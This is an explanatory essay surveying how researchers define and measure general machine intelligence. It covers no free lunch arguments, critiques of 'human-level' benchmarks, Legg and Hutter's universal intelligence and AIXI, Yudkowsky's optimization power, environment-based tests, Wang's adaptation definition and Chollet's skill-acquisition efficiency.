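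Suppose a program must learn which mushrooms are edible from their colour (red or brown) and whether they have spots. There are four kinds of mushroom, so there are 16 ways to label them edible or poisonous. The program is given the correct labels for three kinds and must guess the fourth. Two of the 16 labellings fit these three labels, and they differ on the fourth. If the two are equally likely, every method of guessing has a 50 per cent chance of being right, including one that ignores any pattern.

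Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system could do well at everything computable. They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. That argument assumes that learning one task does little to help with another.

The no free lunch theorems depend on giving every possible problem equal weight. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Almost all random data are incompressible, and fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of ones and zeros have a description at least 20 digits shorter than the string. Real data usually contain regularities and compress well, so a learner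 that prefers simple patterns can succeed in many fields.

To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the researchers could prove that the networks would generalise well to new cases. They also found that both GPT-3 and untrained language models with random settings assigned higher probabilities to simpler number sequences.

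Two earlier papers make a similar case. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some algorithms outperform others on average if simpler problems have more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if all problems had equal weight, general learning would be futile, which contradicts everyday experience of a highly structured world.

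Wolpert agrees that the theorems do not imply that all problems are equally likely in reality, but warns that showing some are more likely than others is not enough to choose an algorithm, because an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems that occur. Scientists commonly choose between algorithms by testing them on held-back data and keeping the best. Keeping the worst would work equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Hardly anyone would do that, and Wolpert says the preference for the best reflects an assumption about the world that nobody has stated formally. Similarly, the success of learners that prefer simple patterns is evidence about the world, not something mathematics can guarantee.

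The theorems therefore rule out an algorithm that beats all others on every conceivable problem. They do not show that a broadly capable machine is impossible in the real world, or that specialised systems will outperform one there. Goldfeder and colleagues have better evidence for specialisation in AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures because its designers built and trained it for that task. They also cite cases where training a system on several tasks at once makes it worse at some of them. Goldblum and colleagues point to the opposite trend, in which one type of neural network has replaced many specialised designs. These findings are compatible, because a single type of network may suit many fields even if each trained system benefits from concentrating on one.

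### Human-level compared with whom

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define AGI because nobody has settled which people to compare a system with, which tasks to include or how to combine the results. Majumdar therefore calls the term a "sociological comparison".

Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each one occurs, how they are scored, and limits on resources such as time and memory. A system could therefore count as general for one mix of tasks and not for another. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 95 per cent of tasks and always fails one of them. If that task comes to make up 6 per cent of the total, the system no longer qualifies, although nothing inside it has changed. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix can have this effect, but this is true only for a system that barely passes.

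Fletcher and Khan likewise conclude that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". They say that matching people at translation or coding is evidence of a specialised skill under well-defined conditions. Human intelligence is often clearest when goals conflict and information is incomplete.

A missing reference group is a problem that researchers can try to fix, however. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object to comparisons with whichever people are easiest to recruit, often graduate students or online workers, and propose the whole world population as the standard. They rate the difficulty of a test question by the formula

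L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p)

where p is the proportion of the world's people who would answer correctly and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that only one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. A system would have a separate level for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on all these questions. Romero and colleagues take results from existing tests, including international school assessments, and ask a language model to estimate how the rest of the world would do, given differences in age, schooling and health. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's, and the best version had low errors. This is encouraging, but it does not directly test the estimates for people the original tests didn't cover.

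Romero and colleagues compare their scale to the metre, which also began as a convention. Their work answers the complaint that "human-level" is vague, but it does not show that human performance is a good goal.

### AGI as the field's single goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that pursuing AGI damages research. They describe six existing problems in AI that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

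They call the first the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. The range of opinion about AGI illustrates this. LeCun says there is no such thing as general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework put leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four of its academics have argued in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived. These positions can all seem reasonable because each depends on a different meaning of the term.

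Vague concepts also encourage bad science, because imprecise claims are hard to refute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite researchers who treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether this ability corresponded to the human faculty. They also describe a related problem, "generality debt", in which developers rely on a system's supposed flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which a system that is supposed to do everything doesn't have.

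Another problem is that even definitions of intelligence that look purely technical contain value judgements about which abilities are desirable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example, so in their view leaving humans out of the definition does not remove these judgements.

Money and luck can also determine a field's goals, so a field can choose its priorities badly without trying to imitate people. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recall that industry invested heavily in expert systems, which they call a bubble, while neural networks suffered decades of neglect. Hayes and Ford, however, had counted expert systems among AI's underrated successes.

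The last problem is exclusion. AGI is supposed to affect everyone, but a few companies with enormous computing resources have most of the influence over how researchers pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them.

They also consider the reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal but define it better. They admit they cannot rule this out, but they think a single unifying vision conflicts with having many goals, and that the term will attract hype however carefully anyone defines it. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

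The examples Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give show that these problems are real, but they are weaker evidence that aiming at AGI causes them, because they do not compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that does not. The case for specific goals is stronger than the case for abandoning AGI. A team trying to improve a model's long-term memory, for example, would have a specific goal and could measure its progress, even if it took that goal from Hendrycks and colleagues' list of human abilities.

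## Defining intelligence as success across many environments

Researchers who don't use humans as the model still need a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter looked for what expert definitions of human intelligence have in common and reduced it to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave out the capacities psychologists often list, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. A machine might achieve its goals with different capacities, including some that people lack.

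### Agents, environments and total reward

Legg and Hutter borrow the framework of agent, environment and reward from reinforcement learning. The history is the sequence of observations o, rewards r and actions a, written o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub>o<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub>…. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π, which can depend on the whole history. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, and these probabilities can also depend on the whole history.

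Their example is the Two Coins Game. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and can choose 0, 1 or 2. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing 1 is the best policy and earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time, two heads would come up in 81 per cent of rounds, and an agent that kept count would soon switch to guessing 2.

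Legg and Hutter use rewards because they need a way to tell any agent what its goal is. A dog can't understand an explanation of a game's rules, and a machine may not understand language either. Animal trainers use treats to show a dog what they want it to do, and a reward signal does the same for an agent.

They also had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 rounds the quick agent has about 900 and the explorer 936. Researchers usually settle such comparisons with a discount rate, which shrinks rewards the further they are in the future. But someone has to choose the rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted a definition with nothing to adjust. They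 therefore admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The Two Coins Game would qualify if the prize were half a dollar in the first round and halved every round after that. An agent's value in an environment is then its expected total reward:

V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> = E(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> + …) ≤ 1

Here E stands for the average over all possible histories, with likelier histories counting for more.

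### Why simpler environments count for more

For the "wide range of environments", Legg and Hutter take every computable one, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program could work out. A coin toss qualifies, because a program can compute the odds without predicting the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. (This is also why the No Free Lunch theorems, which assume equal weights, do not apply.)

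Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

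Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence that rewards the use of Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes fails. They imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. At first, every "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth, an intelligent player has noticed the pattern and says "Yes" again, but this time the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

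They measure the simplicity of an environment by its Kolmogorov complexity K, here the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight 2<sup>−K</sup>. Universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of the agent's values over the set E of all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

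Complexity here differs from difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure would still be very easy if it gave the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. One difficulty is that Occam's razor is advice about what to believe. It may be wise to try simple explanations first, but that does not mean success in simple environments matters more than success in complicated ones.

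### How the measure ranks agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents simple enough to compare by reasoning. An agent that acts at random misses every pattern and scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, also scores very low, because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight in the formula. A basic learner scores higher than both. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise.

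Remembering more improves an agent's score. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only when it does the opposite of what it did last time. The basic learner cannot exploit this, but a version that remembers its last two actions can. Looking ahead also helps, as in an environment where the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it can slide down in the next round and earn sixteen times what resting would earn in that round. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except when it climbs by chance.

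AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score by construction, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by 2<sup>−K</sup>, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they think some learning algorithms might score as well as people or better.

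### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A has a value of 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game. Agent B has 0.2 in the maze and 1.0 in the card game. If the shortest program for the maze is 3 bits long and the one for the card game is 5 bits long, the scores are:

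A: 2<sup>−3</sup> × 0.9 + 2<sup>−5</sup> × 0.1 ≈ 0.116

B: 2<sup>−3</sup> × 0.2 + 2<sup>−5</sup> × 1.0 ≈ 0.056

On another machine, the card game might take 3 bits and the maze 5. The agents would behave exactly as before, but their ranking would reverse.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 3 bits, card game 5 bits | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Maze 5 bits, card game 3 bits | 0.041 | 0.131 |

Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. But each bit of change in K doubles or halves a weight, so a 20-bit translator allows weights to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

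Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the prior, which is the set of weights given to the environments. In one proof, they take the first action AIXI would choose and define an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with that action, and maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

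Leike and Hutter can also keep the measure unchanged and give AIXI a bad prior. They choose an arbitrary policy and put a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that departing would not end its rewards. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI scores close to the lowest possible value on the ordinary measure. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible value under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

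Leike and Hutter designed these machines to cause problems, and they call them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how short a program other machines need to imitate them, but found that the ratings never settled on fixed values. One could instead accept only machines that short programs can translate to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose that standard.

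Looking for comparisons that hold under any weights does not avoid the problem either. An agent that did at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one would rank higher on every reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that no such agent exists. Wherever two agents first act differently, some computable environment rewards one choice for ever and punishes the other, and another environment does the reverse.

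This means the formula cannot give every agent one objective score. It is less of a problem for the original sentence about achieving goals, and the formula remains useful to anyone who states and defends the weights. Majumdar argued that whether a system counts as general depends on the mix of tasks, and the same is true of universal intelligence. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the subjectivity to treating intelligence as a property of software. Its reasoning is that software affects the world only through an interpreter, and a different interpreter can change the ranking.

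### Incomputability, computing cost and reward

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Finding the shortest program that produces something would require running all the shorter candidates, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a practical test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every kind. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. One computable substitute for K is Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time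 to its length. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) similarly suggests a prior that gives less weight to slow programs, and proposes games as the test environments.

This is a good answer to the complaint about computability, since scientists often estimate quantities they cannot measure exactly. But an estimate is helpful only if the quantity is definite, and this one changes with the reference machine.

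Another objection is that the measure ignores the cost of thinking. AIXI has the highest score and would need unlimited computing power, whereas Wang makes insufficient resources part of the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that nobody would call a rat more intelligent than a person because it learned and solved problems equally well with a smaller brain. They treat efficiency as a separate and important goal for engineers. Their measure does favour agents that learn from few observations, because slow learners miss rewards. The rat supports their use of the word "intelligent", but a designer with a fixed budget still needs to know how well an agent can perform within it. (Legg and Hutter give a similar answer to philosophers who object that a giant table of answers could score well: only performance matters.)

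Another complaint is that the formula reduces every goal to a numerical reward from the environment. The physical universe provides no such rewards. People feel pain when they touch something hot, but the feeling arises inside them. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they treat this system as part of the environment for convenience. They do not let the agent control its own rewards, because a perfect agent would simply give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs.

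Rewards can represent many goals, from winning at chess to writing a prize-winning novel, but they measure how well an agent pursues a goal that someone else has set. If a cat were rewarded with treats but ignored them and hunted instead, it would score badly however skilfully it hunted. As Legg and Hutter point out, a score based on rewards also combines two abilities, because an agent must work out what the task is before it can solve it.

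### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed a related measure that needs no reward signal. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he starts with a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best by some set of preferences. An agent's optimization power depends on how small a share of the possibilities is at least as good as the outcome it achieved:

optimization power = −log<sub>2</sub>(share of outcomes at least as good)

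Suppose a gardener can arrange a flower bed in 1,024 ways and ends up with the fourth best by her own preferences. Four of the 1,024 arrangements, or one in 256, are at least as good as hers, so she has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Each extra bit would halve that fraction.

A single good result could be luck, and a beaver builds dams very well but is good at little else. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as the ability to optimize efficiently in many domains, and proposed measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used. By this measure, the rat in Legg and Hutter's example would be more intelligent than the person, because it achieved the same results with fewer resources.

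Both definitions judge an agent by its results and use no human model. Yudkowsky's needs only a ranking of outcomes, so an observer can apply it to an agent that pursues its own goals, provided the observer can work out what those goals are. The cat would get credit for its hunting. But someone still has to decide how to count the possible outcomes. If 512 of the gardener's 1,024 arrangements differed only in the position of one label, her score in bits would depend on whether those 512 were counted separately. This choice affects Yudkowsky's measure much as the choice of reference machine affects universal intelligence.

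### Tests without human judges

In an environment-based test, a program generates the tasks and calculates the score, so nobody has to judge whether the answers seem intelligent. Insa Cabrera's 2011 master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, lists the need for a human judge among the defects of the Turing test. The project behind the thesis aimed to put people, animals, machines and perhaps even extraterrestrials on one scale.

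The oldest test of this kind is the C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998. Test takers supply the missing letter in a series, and the designers grade each series by its Kt complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the series interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. The designers keep only series for which no rival rule of similar length gives a different answer. Legg and Hutter admire the test but object that the person or machine taking it only watches, and they write that success in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

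Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test in which an agent interacts with randomly generated environments. Each environment is a program written one random bit at a time. A given program of n bits has probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, so the test favours shorter programs without calculating their Kolmogorov complexity, K. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled environments. The reference machine runs a version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction that produces random values. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps in a round. One bit in each program determines whether the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

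They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the ranking was as they expected. The random agent came last. An agent that tracked only the average reward of each action came next, followed by three increasingly sophisticated learning programs. MC-AIXI, a simplified form of AIXI that a computer can run, came first. It lost its lead with fewer rounds because its detailed model of the world takes longer to learn.

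The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed details of the reference machine, such as the number of symbols it could use. This is some evidence that ordinary choices of machine do not cause the severe failures that Leike and Hutter constructed. But these were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness call the result a single data point. They note that a more complex machine could resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and basic physics, so that a task's weight reflected how often it occurs in reality. Such a machine would be much harder to build.

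### People against a simple learning program

In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any point and still have a score. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) explain in *Comparing humans and AI agents* how the test makes Legg and Hutter's idea more practical. The test uses a finite sample of environments and a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity (K), takes time into account, and adapts task complexity to the agent.

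Insa-Cabrera and colleagues then gave a simplified version, without the adaptation or the timing, to people and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring in each situation. The 20 people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers aged between 20 and 50. Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around it in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could move or stay put, and had to work out which character was which and where the rewards would be. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't reveal which character was Evil. Each test had seven environments and 350 moves in total.

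Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random play would average 0. People averaged 0.237 and the Q-learning program 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse in more complex environments. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.257 for people and −0.444 for the program.

Some features of the design favoured Q-learning. For example, the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for it, each over 1,000 sessions, and kept the best. The study was a small pilot, so it cannot show that people and Q-learning are equally good even at this game. But it is striking that the people had no clear advantage over such a simple program.

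Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They mainly blame its weighting, which gives most of the weight to very simple environments and so leaves little room for building on earlier knowledge or dealing with other agents, where they expect people to do well. Legg and Veness, discussing related experiments, suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter raised another possibility in 2007, that people are specialists and would not score especially high on a truly universal scale.

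The researchers rejected the score because it conflicted with what they already believed about people and Q-learning. That is reasonable, as it would be to reject a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and steam. But it means people still decide whether the test is a good one, so the definition removes them from the scoring more completely than from the choice of what to score.

### Proposals since 2025

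*On the universal definition of intelligence* describes the definition as among the closest things researchers have to a consensus. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in Universal AI, the theoretical ideal that AIXI represents. They place artificial superintelligence between human-level AGI and that ideal, and describe it informally as more capable than large organisations of people. Although the continuum ends in a mathematical ideal, the report still describes both AGI and superintelligence by comparing them with people.

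*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite one, in order to study how much energy intelligent systems need:

I(π) = w<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>(π) + w<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>(π) + … + w<sub>n</sub>P<sub>n</sub>(π)

P is the agent's performance on a task, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight of that task. Anyone can calculate this score, but the formula no longer supplies the weights, so its users must choose them. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) instead defines intelligence more generally, as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. It presents Legg and Hutter's measure as the special case in which the concept is reward-maximising behaviour.

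The most developed new test is a successor to the C-test. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a large language model as the reference machine. A program is now a prompt in ordinary language. For example, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" generates a series that begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia. The difficulty of continuing a series t in the intended way s is

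Kt(s | t) = min<sub>p</sub> [c(p | t) + log<sub>2</sub> τ(p | t)]

where p is any prompt that makes the model produce the right continuation. The cost c is the prompt's length in bits, and it is lower the more probable the model finds the prompt after seeing the series. The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes is τ. If the model continues 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 correctly without any prompt, c is zero. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the work in a systematic search for the answer.

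Examiners can start from a rule and check the series it produces, which is much easier than finding the rule from the series. They can therefore write questions that no existing system can answer and estimate the difficulty of those questions in advance. Hernández-Orallo used a reference model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to test twelve language models. Performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The certified questions beyond the ability of GPT5Sol, the strongest of the twelve, covered a range of about 190 bits.

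This makes the reference machine much less arbitrary, but it does so by building human culture into the scale. Hernández-Orallo regards this as an advantage, since the old C-test machines had no knowledge. A series of English monarchs now counts as easy because a few common words are enough to specify it for a model trained on human text. An intelligent agent that had never encountered English history would find the same series very hard.

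## Defining intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

A high score in an environment does not show how the agent acquired its ability. The agent might have worked out a game for itself in ten minutes, or its builders might have written the winning moves into its program. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, and treat the skills a system already has as weak evidence of intelligence.

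François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to explain why. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, and could have learned many other things. In the 1970s many researchers assumed that a machine would also need general abilities, such as planning and several kinds of learning. But when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess program and very little about human thought. Neither the program nor the knowledge behind it was useful for anything except similar board games.

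Chollet argues that developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. In the extreme case, a program could store a good move for a vast number of situations and look up the nearest match. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would fail in a situation unlike those in its table.

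Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its product. When researchers write a chess program, they display intelligence, and the program is the product. AI researchers often complain that critics move the goalposts by denying that a task needs intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process with the product.

### Wang's definition: adapting with too little knowledge and time

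In the 1990s, Pei Wang proposed a definition of intelligence based on learning. Wang defends it in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by asking what makes a definition useful for research. A dictionary definition records how people use a word, whereas a working definition gives researchers a goal. A good working definition stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is simple.

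According to Wang, every working definition of AI specifies some way in which a machine should resemble a human mind. The table describes five.

| Resemblance in | What the machine shares with people | Example | Wang's main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | What it perceives, its internal states and its actions | Brain simulation | It leaves no room for other kinds of intelligence |
| Behaviour | What it perceives and its actions | Turing's imitation game | Human behaviour also depends on biology and culture |
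| Capability | Solutions to particular hard problems | Nils Nilsson's "employment test", the share of human jobs a machine can do | A rigid program can solve hard problems |
| Function | Ways of getting from a problem to a solution, such as reasoning or planning | Most AI textbooks | Researchers develop each function separately and then cannot combine them |
| Principle | A general rule that connects a lifetime of experience to behaviour | Wang's own definition | Many researchers doubt that such a neat rule exists |

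Wang does not think the five approaches will eventually converge, because a design that serves one goal may be wrong for another. Even a perfect simulation of a brain, for example, would not reproduce human behaviour without a human body and experience.

Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This shortage has three aspects. The system is finite, so its speed and memory are limited. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning nobody restricts what it may have to deal with. A doctor on a night shift works under all three conditions. Patients arrive without warning, delay can harm them, and some have illnesses the doctor has never seen.

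Wang defines adapting as using past experience to prepare for the future, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed procedure is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and nothing helps in a completely unpredictable one, so intelligence is an advantage only where conditions change, but not too fast.

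Wang's own program, NARS, illustrates the idea. It combines small reasoning steps as it goes, rather than following a complete procedure for each type of problem, and divides its time among tasks according to priorities that it learns from experience. If a user asks the same question twice, it may take a different route and reach a different answer because it has learned something in between.

Wang also uses the definition to argue against the idea of a superintelligence that people could not understand. If intelligence is a set of solvable problems, machines can keep adding to the set indefinitely. But if it is a principle that people already understand, a machine that follows it may be more powerful than people but will still be comprehensible. This conclusion is not justified, because people who know a system's principle may still be unable to follow what it does, as commentators found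 when AlphaGo surprised them.

Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined "intelligence" but not "artificial". Rapaport also rejects the contrast between intelligence and computation, because Wang admits that a computer ultimately runs algorithms and because AI researchers have always used heuristics, which Rapaport describes as algorithms that solve a similar problem well enough to stand in for the original. Rapaport would instead define AI as "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition a computer can carry out. In response to Wang's worry about separate functions, Rapaport suggests that a central system could coordinate them, and notes that mathematics and physics have progressed despite being fragmented.

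Rapaport is right that a system can work with too little knowledge while running algorithms, since NARS does both. But this undermines only Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation, not his definition of intelligence.

A more serious difficulty is that Wang gives results so little weight. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight, because people do so when they call animals or human experts intelligent. It adds that this change would also bring the definition closer to research on reinforcement learning. Wang's definition also lacks a scale. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that one system can be more intelligent than another even if no number expresses by how much.

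### Chollet's definition: skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet does offer a number. He defines the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skills across a chosen range of tasks. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. The value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. To define the other terms, Chollet imagines the shortest program that performs the task well enough, which he calls a solution.

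- Priors are the share of the information in the solution that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. If a slow learner needs to see the same thing several times, it counts each time.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that would still be missing if one had the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

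Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a preference for simple explanations on average, but in some tasks that preference is a handicap. For example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. The next point, −0.1, is also labelled "true", so the rule fails. A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, although storing them takes more space and would have seemed pointless during training.

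Suppose two systems, A and B, reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. Let value times skill be 1. Each system starts with a fifth of the solution, so its priors are 0.2. A absorbs information the first time, so its experience is 0.8, while B needs many repetitions, so its experience is 2.8.

A: 1 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6

B: 1 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2

They would score the same on a test of skill, but A scores three times as high on Chollet's measure. If the builders of another system had given it the whole solution at the start, its generalization difficulty and its score would both be zero, however well it performed.

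Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as universal intelligence does. People also have to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet says that many definitions may be valid and offers this one as a guide for research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. This doubt is reasonable, because most people would call an experienced judge intelligent for the quality of her reasoning, even if she now learns new things slowly.

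### Whether people should remain the reference

Chollet agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is specialised, but draws the opposite conclusion, writing that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary." He argues that if no learner can do well at every conceivable problem, a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He accepts that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and have value.

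A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet therefore bases his tests on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. This knowledge includes objects and simple physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. A test based on it should not use words, arrows or pictures of cats, because people have to learn what those mean.

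Goldfeder and colleagues consider Chollet's definition the closest to how they define their own goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Because they focus on how fast an agent learns, a tester can use any task the agent has not yet learned instead of an endless checklist of skills.

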